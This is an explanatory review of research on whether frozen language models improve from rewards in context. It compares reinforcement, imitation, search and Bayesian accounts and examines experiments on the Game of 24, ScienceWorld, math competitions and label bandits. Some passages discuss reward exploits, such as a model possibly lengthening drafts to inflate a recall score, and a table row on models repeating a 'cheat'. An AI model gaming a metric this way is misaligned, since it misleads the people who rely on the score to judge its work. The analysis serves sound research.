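# Do language models perform reinforcement learning in context?

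## Learning from reward without changing the model

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the improvement a language model shows over a series of attempts when it reads its earlier attempts and the reward each one earned before making a new attempt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input text into output text, do not change.

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is named after reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program usually learns by changing its weights, which takes a lot of computation. ICRL needs only a longer prompt, and *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the main reason to care about it.

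Researchers disagree about whether language models perform reinforcement learning in context. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues that large language models do so while they generate text. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models mostly imitate the attempts in their context and make little use of the rewards. Any improvement may also come from a surrounding program that keeps the best attempts, or from the model using its history to work out which task it faces.

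### How the context changes what a frozen model does

A trained network is a fixed function from input to output. A language model's input is its context, all the text it receives before it answers, and its output is a set of probabilities for what comes next. Adding a few lines to the context changes those probabilities without changing the function. The familiar case is in-context learning (ICL). For example, if a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model continues in French.

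Kwon and colleagues write the model's behaviour in episode *t* as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | *q*, *C*<sub>t</sub>), where *q* is the task description, θ is the model's weights and *C*<sub>t</sub> is the record of episodes 1 to *t* − 1. The weights stay fixed, but *C*<sub>t</sub> grows by one entry per episode, so the behaviour can change. They call the simplest version direct ICRL, in which the record holds raw attempts and rewards, with no summaries or reflections.

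A language model that receives rewards in its context is like a cook who can no longer form new memories. Every morning he makes an omelette, a friend marks it out of ten, and he writes down in a notebook what he did and what mark he got. By the next morning he has forgotten all of it, but he reads the notebook before he starts. The notebook corresponds to the model's context, and his skill, which is the same as on the first day, corresponds to the model's weights.

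One morning's cooking, from cracking the eggs to hearing the mark, is an episode. His notes on what he did, without the mark, are the trajectory, and the mark is the reward. His policy is the set of probabilities with which he picks each possible action in each situation. For example, when the butter foams, he turns the heat down four times out of five. If the friend also marks the butter and the fold, the total of all the morning's marks is the return. Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is *r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> and so on. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum.

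This kind of learning has two difficulties. Suppose the best omelette in the notebook scored 7. The cook can make it again, or he can try putting a lid on the pan, which the notebook doesn't mention and which may make the omelette worse. Trying the lid to find out is called exploration. Sutton and Barto point out in the field's standard textbook that a learner fails if it only explores or only repeats what has worked.

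The other difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused the reward. If an omelette gets a 3, the cause could be the salt, the heat or the cheap butter. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a common shortcut is to assume that the actions closest in time to the reward caused it. A cook who follows that rule will blame the parsley he added last, even if the problem was a cold pan ten minutes earlier.

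Song and colleagues print a log with the same structure from ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments. The task is to make water change state. In one attempt the model earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water there and 2 for switching on the stove in the kitchen, for a return of 71. In the next attempt it gave the stove command before going to the kitchen. The game did not recognise the command, and the return was 69. To learn from these two records, a reader has to notice that the missing two points were for switching on the stove, and that the command earns them only in the kitchen.

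### Two set-ups that share one name

In the studies by Song and Kwon, the model attempts the same problem repeatedly. One of Song's tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, by arithmetic to reach 24. The numbers are the same in every episode, so the model can score well by repeating an answer that worked. Most of the difficulty is in finding such an answer the first time.

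Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) use the term ICRL for a different setting in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. Their model labels a stream of different inputs, for instance by assigning one of 77 labels to each question from a bank's customers. After each guess, it receives feedback on whether the guess was right. The rule connecting questions to labels stays the same, but the model is not told what it is. Each episode is one guess long, a format known as a contextual bandit. Copying an old answer helps only when the new question has the same label, so the model has to generalise.

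The two settings also differ in how much a model can learn from feedback. In the bank task, "right" reveals the correct label for that question, while "wrong" rules out one label and leaves 76. Removing the wrong guesses from the history therefore leaves a list of correctly labelled examples, which is the usual input for in-context learning. In the Game of 24, a failed attempt may contain a useful first step, and in a task with graded scores, a middling attempt can be a good starting point for a better one. A result about failures in one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

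Who produced the history also matters. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) separates offline deployment, in which the model acts on a ready-made history, from online deployment, in which the history starts empty and fills up with the model's own choices. Exploration helps only online, where the model's current choice affects what its history will later contain. Offline tests let an experimenter change the scores while holding the attempts constant. Changing the scores online may also change the model's later attempts, so after a few episodes the conditions may differ in both scores and attempts.

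### Where the reward gets in

A reward can influence the next attempt through a program that decides which earlier attempts go into the context. Monea and colleagues compare Naive, which keeps every attempt, with Naive+, which keeps only those with a positive reward. Every attempt kept under Naive+ is labeled "correct", so the label gives the model no information. The reward affects the model only through the choice of attempts, and the model could benefit from that choice without understanding what a reward is.

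The reward can also reach the model as text. Song and colleagues put the tag "Reward:" and a number after each scored step, while Monea and colleagues give the verdict in words. The model can supply the number itself. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 both produced the steps and graded them on a scale from 0 to 3. The reward can only have an effect if the model reads it, connects it to the right attempt and responds to it.

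Some prompts also tell the model when to explore or how to use reward. Song and colleagues tell the model in some episodes to give an answer unlike all its earlier ones, and in others to use those earlier answers to reach a higher reward. In one version of their method, the two instructions alternate between even and odd episodes, so the researchers decide when the model explores. In their ScienceWorld prompt, Kwon and colleagues go further and tell the model to "imitate higher-return behavior". A model that does this shows that it can follow an instruction that refers to a number, which is a real ability, but a different one from picking up the value of reward unprompted. By contrast, their prompt for programming tasks only introduces the earlier attempts and their test success rates.

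Most published systems use more than one of these routes at once, so a rising score does not show which of them caused the improvement.

### Four accounts

According to the reinforcement account, the model literally performs reinforcement learning. It explores, and it uses rewards to adjust what it does next. As Kwon and colleagues describe the prediction, attempts with high rewards should become more likely to reappear and attempts with low rewards less likely. A major strength of the account is that it explains why failures are useful, since a low score shows the model what to avoid. Song and colleagues use this to distinguish their method from others. Their method keeps the failures in, and they consider methods that show a model only its top-scoring attempts closer to learning from demonstrations. The account still needs an explanation of how a model trained mainly to continue text would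 acquire such a procedure.

On the imitation account, the model produces more of what it sees. Its earlier attempts show the expected format, the commands the game accepts and the kind of code the problem calls for, so they can help even if the rewards beside them have no effect. Kwon and colleagues defend this view, citing an older finding that in-context examples still help when their labels are random. The account has trouble explaining steady improvement, because an imitator that sees many average attempts should produce another average attempt unless something adds better attempts to the context or identifies which are better.

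On the search account, scores can improve without the model learning. The model proposes variants, and a program, or an instruction to improve on the best attempt so far, determines which ones are kept. The simplest search has no memory. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. A plot of the best score so far will rise, although the tenth try is no better than the first. Sutton and Barto describe a close relative, evolutionary methods, which test whole policies, keep those that score highest and vary them at random. Their book leaves these methods out because they don't use information about which situations a policy met or which actions it chose there.

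According to the Bayesian account, the model uses the history to infer a set of probabilities over the tasks it might be facing, called its belief, and acts on that belief. It starts with a prior learned in training. Each reward then multiplies a task's probability by how likely the reward would be under that task, and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior. For example, a low score on a long answer makes tasks that reward short answers more probable.

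The Bayesian account describes the model's answers as inferences from a history and a prior, and leaves open how the model produces them. It therefore doesn't compete with the other three accounts in the way they compete with each other. A procedure that raises the probability of rewarded actions may come close to correct Bayesian updating. Imitation can also be inference, about what kind of text this is and how it would continue. In a search loop, the model proposing new attempts could update its beliefs as the kept attempts change. So evidence for the Bayesian account does not by itself count against any of the others.

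### Behaving like a reinforcement learner and being one

Much of the argument is about what "reinforcement learning" means. Sutton and Barto use the term for a problem, a class of methods for solving it and a field of study, and they warn that mixing up the problem and the methods causes much confusion. They count any method well suited to the problem as a reinforcement learning method, so a model that reliably gained reward from experience would qualify, whatever its internals. The essay *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* observes that if "actions" can include things like forming a representation, their definition covers far more than people normally mean by the term.

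Researchers who run these experiments use different criteria for what counts as reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues think it matters that failures contribute to the learning. Monea and colleagues discard failures in their more successful methods but still call the process reinforcement learning, because the model has to find the successes itself by exploring, whereas in ordinary in-context learning a human annotator provides them. They call the resemblance to in-context learning "cosmetic". A system that learns only from its own successes could therefore count as reinforcement learning by Monea's criterion but not by Song's.

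A stronger claim is that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning that some steps in its computation from context to answer, for instance, estimate how good each option is and shift the probabilities to match. Behaviour is weaker evidence for this claim. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes a similar point about optimizers, which are systems that search internally for options that score well on some objective. A system is an optimizer because of its internal structure, not merely because its behaviour maximizes something.

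Two rules for choosing among three buttons can produce the same behavior even if only one of them estimates payouts. One rule averages the payouts of each button and presses the one with the highest average. The other presses whichever button paid last. If one button always pays and the others never do, the two rules make identical choices after the first payout. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their case for reinforcement learning is a "duck test", meaning that it rests on outward resemblance.

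*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a mechanism from behaviour more directly. It studies networks that were trained on many tasks and can then improve at new ones with frozen weights, and it argues that the only plausible explanation seems to be that some reinforcement learning process happens inside them. It leaves open how the weights make this possible and why training should produce such weights. The inference is weaker for a general-purpose language model, which has many other ways to use the text it is given.

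It is also easy to describe a change in behaviour as if it were reinforcement learning. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's action probabilities before and after hints are added to its prompt, and uses the difference to estimate how much better or worse each action is. The paper grants that the change is not an explicit optimization process, but assumes that some reward function exists that would account for it. This assumption is reasonable for extracting useful signals from a model, but it is not evidence that the model was pursuing a reward.

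### Three answers and their scores

Suppose a model has answered the same question three times. Answers A, B and C scored 2, 7 and 4 out of 10, and the model's context contains all three answers and their scores.

A reinforcement learner should now favour B. Suppose the three answers start out equally likely. We subtract the average score of 4.33 from each answer's score, add half the result to that answer's log-probability, and rescale. B then has a probability of 77 percent, C 17 percent and A 6 percent. If the scores of A and B were swapped, A would have 77 percent and B 6 percent. The factor of one half is arbitrary, but the account depends only on the direction of the shift. A full learner would also reserve some probability for an untried answer D, since a score above 7 is possible.

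Under pure imitation, the model's fourth answer will resemble A, B or C, in proportions that depend on how probable each is under the model and perhaps on where each appears in the prompt. Swapping the scores of A and B will not change those proportions. In a milder form of imitation, the model may copy whichever answer has the high score, because high marks in its training texts often appear next to things worth copying. It will then pick B, or A after the swap, as a reinforcement learner would. To distinguish this milder imitation from reinforcement learning, one could give all three answers low scores, such as 2, 1 and 2. A reinforcement learner told that the scale runs to ten should try something different, while an imitator will produce something like the bad examples.

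In a search, the program keeps B, drops A and C, and prompts the model for a variation on B. If the variation scores 8, it replaces B; if it scores 6, B stays. The effect of the swap depends on where it happens. If the program itself receives the swapped scores, it keeps A and the search continues from the wrong answer. If the experimenter swaps only the scores shown in the prompt and the program still sorts by the true ones, it keeps B and the search goes on much as before.

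To illustrate the Bayesian account, suppose there are two possible tasks, one that rewards answers like B and one that rewards answers like A. C earns a 4 in both, so its score is uninformative. The model starts out 80 percent sure of the first task and expects a scorer to mix up A and B one time in ten. Seeing 2 for A and 7 for B raises its confidence in the first task to 97 percent (0.8 × 0.9 against 0.2 × 0.1). Seeing 7 for A and 2 for B instead lowers it to 31 percent (0.8 × 0.1 against 0.2 × 0.9), and A becomes more likely to score well. If the model had started at 95 percent, those same scores would have lowered its confidence only to 68 percent, and it would still answer B despite them.

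That last case makes tests with swapped scores harder to interpret. If a model's behavior does not change when the scores are swapped, it may be imitating without using the scores, or it may process them but be influenced more by its prior. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish a model that fails to read the reward from one that reads it but still follows its own preferences.

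The same reasoning applies to other tests, including one with a reward exploit, which is a way to get high reward without doing what the task-giver wanted. For example, if the cook's friend marked the omelettes from photographs, the cook could get higher marks by improving the lighting. The predictions below are for each account on its own, though a real system may well mix them.

| Test | Reinforcement | Imitation | Search | Bayesian |
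|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the rewards | Scores fall to the level without any history, or below it | Little change | Little change if the program still sorts by true scores; otherwise a sharp fall | Depends on the prior: a weak one gives way to the flipped scores, a strong one holds |
| Filter the history so that only successes remain | Little gain, possibly a loss, since failures also teach | Large gain, since only good attempts remain to copy | Gain, since filtering is what drives the improvement | Little gain, possibly a loss, since failures are evidence about the task |
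| Remove the selecting program | Improvement continues | Gains shrink to what seeing any attempts provides | Improvement stops, unless an instruction takes over the selecting | Improvement continues |
| Offer an unknown option | The model tries it at times, more so when many episodes remain | The model rarely picks it, as no attempt in the context shows it | It turns up only if a proposed variant happens to include it | The model tries it if the prior gives it a fair chance of being best |
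| Offer a cheat | The model may find it by exploring, and repeats it more and more once it has paid | The model repeats it if it is in the context, about as readily as any other attempt | The program keeps it as soon as one proposal contains it and scores well | The model repeats it if the high reward makes a task in which it is wanted, or allowed, more probable |

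## Score curves over repeated attempts

The most direct evidence for in-context reinforcement learning is a graph in which a frozen model's score rises from one attempt to the next. Song and colleagues make the fullest case that such a rise is reinforcement learning, in a paper posted in May 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026. They test models on an arithmetic puzzle, story writing, a simulated science lab, competition mathematics and reconstructing research abstracts. They include graphs for every task except mathematics, for which they give only final scores. Some of the graphs could look much the same if the model ignored its rewards, so it matters what each one plots and compares.

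### An earlier method that chose actions in code

In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (2023), Brooks, Walls and colleagues showed a frozen model improving at six toy tasks. Policy iteration is a standard reinforcement learning procedure that alternates two steps. The learner estimates how much reward each action leads to under its current policy, then switches to the action with the highest estimate.

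To estimate an action's value, their program uses Codex, OpenAI's code model, to simulate the rest of the episode. Given a prompt containing moments from real play, the model repeatedly predicts the reward, whether the episode ends, the next state and the next action, until the simulated episode is over. The program adds up the discounted simulated rewards for each available action and plays the action with the highest total. It then stores the real episode, so later prompts contain better play, which improves the simulated episodes.

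The six tasks were small. In one, the player walks along a chain of eight positions and must declare that it has arrived when it reaches position 4. Others included a three-by-three maze, a game of catching a falling ball, and a game of shooting two descending aliens. Over four random seeds per task, the system was the only one of the four methods compared that found good policies in all six. In the alien game, it first learned to hit one alien and then built on that to hit both. A comparison version without the action-choosing step acted at random until it had three successes and then imitated them, but it had only one or two successes by the end of the alien game. Of the language models tried, only the largest Codex model learned consistently. The prompts also included hints, such as whether the current position matched the goal.

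Here, a line of ordinary code improves the policy by picking the largest of several totals. The experiment shows that a language model can supply the predictions a reinforcement learning algorithm needs, but not whether a model can improve the policy itself.

### Song's prompting loop

Song and colleagues took the choosing program away. Their algorithm needs a language model, a task description, a reward function, a store for past experience and a number of episodes. It runs as follows:

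1. Build a prompt from everything in the store, the task description and a short instruction.
2. Let the model write its answer.
3. Score the answer, either as a whole or step by step.
4. Put the answer and its scores in the store, and go back to step 1.

The store keeps as many past attempts as fit in the context, with rewards as the only feedback. Song and colleagues left out written criticism, selection of the best attempts and other common additions, so that any gain would have to come from the model.

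The short instruction still directs the model to explore or to exploit. The exploration version requires an answer "completely different for any steps from every single one of the previous attempts". Song and colleagues call the schedule that alternates between the two instructions ICRL Preset. In ICRL Autonomous, the model sees both options in every episode and picks one.

Their duck test consists of five observations one would expect of a reinforcement learner. The reward goes up, the model both explores and exploits, answers improve as the context grows, they get worse when the store keeps only the last three episodes, and they get worse when the rewards are missing. Two of these are weaker evidence of reinforcement learning than they seem. In ICRL Preset, the success rate zigzags as the model alternates between exploring and exploiting episodes, but the researchers wrote that alternation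 into the prompts. Keeping only three episodes would also hurt a learner that ignores rewards, because it would have fewer examples to imitate and could not see the older answers it had tried.

### Two ways a curve can rise without learning

Many graphs of this kind plot the best score so far, also called the running maximum, which rises even under plain resampling. To see how fast, suppose each attempt gets a random score, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all *n* scores fall below some value *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the expected best score is

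∫₀¹ (1 − *x*ⁿ) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1).

If a model doesn't learn and its scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected best score so far is 0.50 after one attempt, 0.91 after ten and 0.98 after fifty. This curve climbs steeply and then levels off, as learning curves usually do. To tell the two apart, a researcher can plot the score of the current attempt, or compare the method with the best of the same number of independent attempts, a baseline known as best-of-N.

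Best-of-N does not account for the advantage of avoiding repeats. Suppose a question has 50 possible answers, the model is equally likely to give each one, and only one is right. Fifty independent tries find it with probability 1 − (49/50)⁵⁰, or 64 percent, because many of the tries repeat earlier ones. A model that can see its earlier answers and never repeats one is certain to find it by the fiftieth try. It can do this without any rewards, because it only needs to know which answers it has already tried.

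A graph of this model's score on each attempt would show no improvement, because each of its 50 tries has the same 2 percent chance of being right. The graph would start to rise only if the model could tell that it had found the right answer and went back to it.

### The Game of 24

Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 puzzles from the Game of 24 and 50 attempts at each. After every attempt, they used a second prompt to have the same model grade each step 3 if the remaining numbers could surely still make 24, 1 if they probably could, and 0 if they could not. They used a computer algebra program to check the answers for the final results, but never showed the model those checks.

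| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 6% |
| One answer with long reasoning | 47% |
| Reflexion | 44% |
| Self-Refine | 47% |
| Best-of-N | 49% |
| ICRL Autonomous | 84% |
| ICRL Preset | 90% |

In Reflexion, the model writes a reflection on each attempt and reads it before the next. In Self-Refine, it criticises its answer in words and revises it. The table reports best-so-far results, so 90 percent means the model found a correct answer at least once in 50 attempts for 90 of the 100 puzzles. Best-of-N is scored the same way, because Song and colleagues let the algebra program pick its best answer. Resampling alone therefore cannot explain the gap between 49 and 90 percent.

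Avoiding repeats might explain part of it. If the model had a 6 percent chance on every puzzle, 50 independent tries would solve about 95 percent of them (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). The actual figure was 49 percent, so the chances must be very uneven, with the model solving some puzzles fairly often and others almost never. On the hard ones it may well be repeating the same few wrong answers, and an instruction to do something different would push it away from them. Avoiding repeats helps only if the wrong answers cluster in this way. There are 3,888 ways to combine four numbers in three steps (36 × 18 × 6), so a blind guesser would gain almost nothing by avoiding repeats over 50 tries.

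Song and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the gain comes only from varied guessing followed by picking the best guess. They ran the loop with only the exploration instruction and no rewards. The best-so-far curve was significantly lower than that of the full method, and they conclude that varied guessing doesn't account for the whole gain. This is fair evidence against the repeat explanation, but the control is stricter than it needs to be because it tells the model to differ in every step. In one printed attempt, for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model added 9 and 10, subtracted 13 and was left with 4 and 6. Both steps earned a 3. It then added 4 and 6 to get 10, when multiplying them would have given 24. The obvious next attempt would keep the first two steps and change the last, but the instruction rules that out. The control may therefore do badly because the model can't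 build on a partly correct solution. A control that banned only repeats of whole answers would be a better test.

Giving the model the exploitation instruction in every episode, with rewards, worked about as well as the full method. The instructions to explore were therefore unnecessary, and the benefit seems to come from asking the model to improve on scored attempts. The reinforcement account predicts this, as does the version of the search account in which an instruction takes over the selecting.

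The model grades itself, so it receives no outside information about the puzzle during these 50 attempts. Song and colleagues still expect improvement because checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, though they suspect that the best achievable performance is lower than with outside feedback. In *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model likewise refines its answers using rewards it assigns to itself. In the Game of 24, the model may not need the grades to recognise a success, because a correct solution visibly ends in 24. The result shows that a model can make better use of its own judgement over many attempts, but not that it can learn something it could learn only from the reward.

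### Creative writing

The writing task gives the model four unrelated sentences and asks for four coherent paragraphs, each ending in one of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the passages and also gave the reward, a score from 1 to 10 for coherence compared with a fixed reference paragraph about daybreak. For the final comparison, Song and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges pairs of answers, with a correction for length.

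Over 100 problems, ICRL's passages won 59.5 percent of comparisons with Reflexion, 78.4 percent with a single answer written after long reasoning, 86.3 percent with Self-Refine and 93.8 percent with best-of-N. The win rate against Reflexion is about 2.7 standard errors above an even split. ICRL was held to a stricter rule than Reflexion and best-of-N, because it had to submit its passage from the fiftieth episode while they submitted their highest-scoring passage out of 50. ICRL's win rates therefore cannot result from selecting its best attempt.

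Best-of-N did worse against ICRL than a single long-reasoning draft did, even though it selected the draft with the highest coherence score out of 50. This suggests that the coherence score is a poor guide to what the final judge prefers, and that part of ICRL's 93.8 percent win rate over best-of-N is due to the baseline's weak selection criterion.

Song and colleagues also ran ICRL and Self-Refine for another 50 episodes. Self-Refine had matched ICRL's coherence score at first, but its score levelled off and then declined, while ICRL's continued to rise. The researchers attribute the decline to Self-Refine's growing context.

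### ScienceWorld

The boiling-water log came from ScienceWorld, a game with 30 kinds of task set in and around a house, in places such as a kitchen, a foundry and a greenhouse. The player types commands and reads what happens. Most commands earn no points, because the player scores only by completing hidden subgoals, which are worth 100 points in total. An episode ends in failure if the player runs out of steps or makes a fatal mistake. For example, the command "focus" tells the game which object the player means to work on, and using it on the wrong object ends the attempt.

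Here the reward comes from outside the model and is also the measure of success. With GPT-4.1 mini as the player, the best return so far, averaged over all tasks, was 88 for ICRL Preset and 87 for ICRL Autonomous. Self-Refine reached 83, best-of-N 75, Reflexion 74, and ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning and acting, 69. ICRL Preset's 13-point lead over best-of-N is far larger than the standard errors, which are about one point. Its lead over Self-Refine is only 5 points, but Song and colleagues let Self-Refine see the current episode's rewards before it wrote its criticism, an advantage ICRL did not have.

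The average return of the current attempt rose steadily too, both for ICRL and for the other methods that keep a history. ICRL also performed best when Song and colleagues compared the methods by dollar cost. That comparison matters because ICRL's long prompts make each attempt expensive.

It is easier to improve at ScienceWorld by copying earlier attempts than one would guess from the scores. If a log shows that focusing on the water in the bathroom earned 66 points, the model has most of what it needs for the next attempt, and repeating the successful commands in order will earn the same points again. The model could pick out those commands by reading the rewards, or by reusing commands that the game accepted and leaving out those that produced an error message. Kwon and colleagues reproduced the improvement over independent sampling in ScienceWorld and on two programming benchmarks, and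 found it nearly as large when the rewards were flipped or missing.

### Competition mathematics

Song and colleagues also tested four open models or model settings on problems from two American school competitions, the AIME and the harder HMMT. They scored each answer with a separate reward model because it gives a finer signal than a check against the known solution. The prompt contained at least 32 earlier attempts, shortened where necessary, and told the model either to try a new method or to refine its best one.

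| Model | Test | No loop | Self-Refine | Reflexion | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
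| Phi-4 | HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4 | AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved. ICRL wins outright in four of these eight rows, ties in three, and loses to Self-Refine on the AIME with Qwen3 in thinking mode. On the writing task, Phi-4 also scored higher with Self-Refine (52 percent) than with ICRL (50 percent). Song and colleagues nevertheless write in their main text that ICRL beats the baselines in all settings.

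Most of the figures are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 problems per test. If so, Qwen3's lead of 46.7 over 43.3 on the AIME is one problem, and so is its loss in thinking mode. The gains for Llama 4 Maverick are larger, at two or more problems in each test. At shorter context lengths, Qwen3 led Self-Refine on the AIME by 6.7 points with 8,000 tokens (word pieces) and tied it with 16,000.

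The comparison also has no best-of-N column. All the methods do better than a single answer, but they all get many tries, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from simply trying again. ICRL's reward model, however, used about a thousandth of the computation that the written feedback needed, and Song and colleagues allowed Reflexion and Self-Refine nearly twice the budget for producing that feedback in the thinking-mode runs.

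### Abstracts the model had never seen

The most informative of Song's experiments used 30 research papers that appeared after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1 mini, so the model could not know their abstracts. The model saw only the titles and had to write the abstracts. The reward and the final score were both ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the wording of the real abstract also appears in the model's version.

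The best of 1,024 independent drafts reached a recall of 0.44. Self-Refine, which is not given the reward, levelled off at 0.45 within a few rounds, and Reflexion reached 0.46. ICRL kept improving over 200 iterations and reached 0.59.

In the Game of 24, the model could in principle have found and checked the answer on its own. Here it can't check a draft against the real abstract, so the reward is its only outside information about how close it came. If the model adds the word "benchmark" to a draft and the score rises slightly, the word is probably in the abstract. Over 200 drafts, small inferences like this could recover much of the wording. The best-of-N baseline is demanding because it gets five times as many drafts as ICRL and selects among them using the same score as the final evaluation.

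A simpler way to raise the score is to write a longer draft. Recall measures how much of the real abstract the draft covers, without penalising extra words, so longer texts tend to score higher. Suppose the real abstract has 100 different words, and a draft of 150 different words contains 44 of them. Adding 150 more words typical of the field might catch another 15. Recall would then rise from 0.44 to 0.59, while the share of the draft's words that appear in the abstract would fall from 29 to 20 percent. Song and colleagues describe no length limit and report no measure that penalises extra words. Best-of-N would benefit less from added length, since its drafts all come from a model writing abstracts of the usual length.

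If the model wrote longer drafts because they had scored better, it did learn from the reward, but it learned about the scoring formula and not about the papers. The gain would count as a small reward exploit. Drafts might also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the reward, for instance because the model adds to the texts in its context each time it rewrites them. The curve would then rise even though the model had learned nothing from the reward.

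Two further runs would settle much of this. One would hold draft length fixed, or score the drafts on a measure that counts precision as well as recall. The other would keep the loop the same but show the model scrambled scores. Song and colleagues ran the loop with all rewards set to zero on the puzzle, writing and ScienceWorld tasks, but they report no such run for the abstracts. Even with both controls, a rise in scores would fit both the search account and the reinforcement account, because the model is instructed to look at its scored drafts and write one that scores higher.

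## Experiments that keep only the successful attempts

Song and colleagues kept failed attempts in the context so that the model could learn from them. Monea and colleagues found that keeping failed attempts hurt performance. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at first labelled 6.2 percent of bank customers' questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 72.2 percent when a program deleted every wrong answer from its history and showed it a random tenth of the right ones, but only to 17.4 percent when the program left everything in.

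### One guess per question

Monea and colleagues used five collections of questions that people had already sorted into categories. Banking77 has 77 kinds of bank query, CLINC150 has 150 kinds of request, NLU has 68 kinds of household command, and TREC has 6 broad types of question or, in a second version, 50 narrower ones. The model guesses a label for each question, such as "declined transfer", and is then told whether the guess was right. It labels 10,000 questions in sequence, or 5,000 for each of the two TREC tasks. Every 500 questions, the researchers test it on up to 500 questions from outside that sequence.

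The prompt never lists the labels, so the model has to guess what the categories are called. It gets some help from constrained decoding, which lets it output only certain strings, presumably the dataset's labels. When the researchers renamed the 77 banking labels to arbitrary numbers, the models' first guesses were right 1 to 2 percent of the time, about the same as picking at random from 77 labels. A model free to write any text would almost never guess the right number.

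Naive keeps every answer, and Naive+ keeps only the right ones. The researchers also tried a method called Stochastic, which stores only right answers but includes each one before a given question with a probability of 0.1. Each question therefore comes with a different sample of past successes, which makes the model's guesses more varied because small changes to a prompt often change its answer. Naive+ gets its variety from a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more frequent. The researchers set the temperature to 2 for Naive+ and to 1, the standard value, for Naive and Stochastic.

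The table shows the percentage of test questions that Qwen2.5-7B labelled correctly. The last column is a ceiling, for which the researchers filled the context with as many correctly labelled examples as would fit.

| Task | No history | Naive | Naive+ | Stochastic | True labels given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 6.2 | 17.4 | 57.2 | 72.2 | 86.2 |
| CLINC150 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 96.0 |
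| NLU | 20.8 | 23.0 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 87.4 |
| TREC-fine | 14.4 | 1.4 | 53.6 | 70.4 | 81.2 |
| TREC | 44.0 | 29.2 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 88.0 |

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The gap between Naive+ and Stochastic is partly due to temperature, because the researchers sampled each method's test answers at that method's own temperature. Before Llama had learned anything, its accuracy on CLINC150 was 9 percent at temperature 2 and 25 percent at temperature 1. The accuracy of Naive+ was also less stable, sometimes dropping sharply before recovering.

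Deleting the failures is not enough on its own. When Stochastic includes every stored success instead of a tenth of them, it still leaves out the failures, but the guesses vary less, and both models the researchers tested this way struggled. Naive+ was steadier at a low temperature than at a high one but levelled off at a lower accuracy.

### Why the wrong answers hurt

If all 77 banking labels are equally likely, being told that a guess is right provides log₂ 77, or about 6.3 bits of information, while being told that it is wrong provides only log₂(77/76), or about 0.02 bits. So it would not be surprising if failed attempts didn't help.

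It is more surprising that wrong answers in the context do damage. Qwen's context window holds about 1,670 banking questions with their answers and verdicts. Under Naive, the model answered about 17 percent of the stream correctly, so a full window would hold roughly 290 right answers, nearly four per label. A model that could ignore the other 1,380 should have done much better than 17 percent. The most likely reason Qwen didn't is that right and wrong answers look almost identical in the history, differing only in the verdict after the label. A model that continues the pattern will copy wrong labels too, which adds more wrong answers to the next prompt. On TREC-fine, Qwen ended at 1.4 percent, below the 2 percent that random guessing among 50 labels would give.

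Sampling reduces the harm from storing failures. When Monea and colleagues let Stochastic store failures as well as successes, Llama still improved, but it reached only 46 percent on Banking77 and 58 percent on CLINC150, compared with 66 and 81 percent with successes alone. With only failures stored, it rose from 17 to 21 percent on Banking77 and fell from 25 to 21 percent on CLINC150. Removing or inverting the verdicts also took away most of the gain.

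The imitation account predicts the large gain from filtering, which is hard to explain under the reinforcement account. But the evidence is limited to models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, which name a label without reasoning first. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. Failures in these tasks are also less informative than failures in the Game of 24.

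### Labels without meaning, and larger models

A label like "declined transfer" describes the questions that belong to it, so the model might improve just by learning the labels' names. To rule this out, Monea and colleagues replaced every label with the word "label" and an arbitrary number. The model could then learn that complaints about refused payments go with, say, label 1042 only by guessing 1042 on such a question and being told it was right.

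Learning was slower but still happened. With Naive+, Llama's accuracy rose from 2 to 45 percent on Banking77 and from 1 to 28 percent on CLINC150. In runs without verdicts, accuracy did not improve. The information clearly comes from the reward here, since neither the questions nor the label names contain it.

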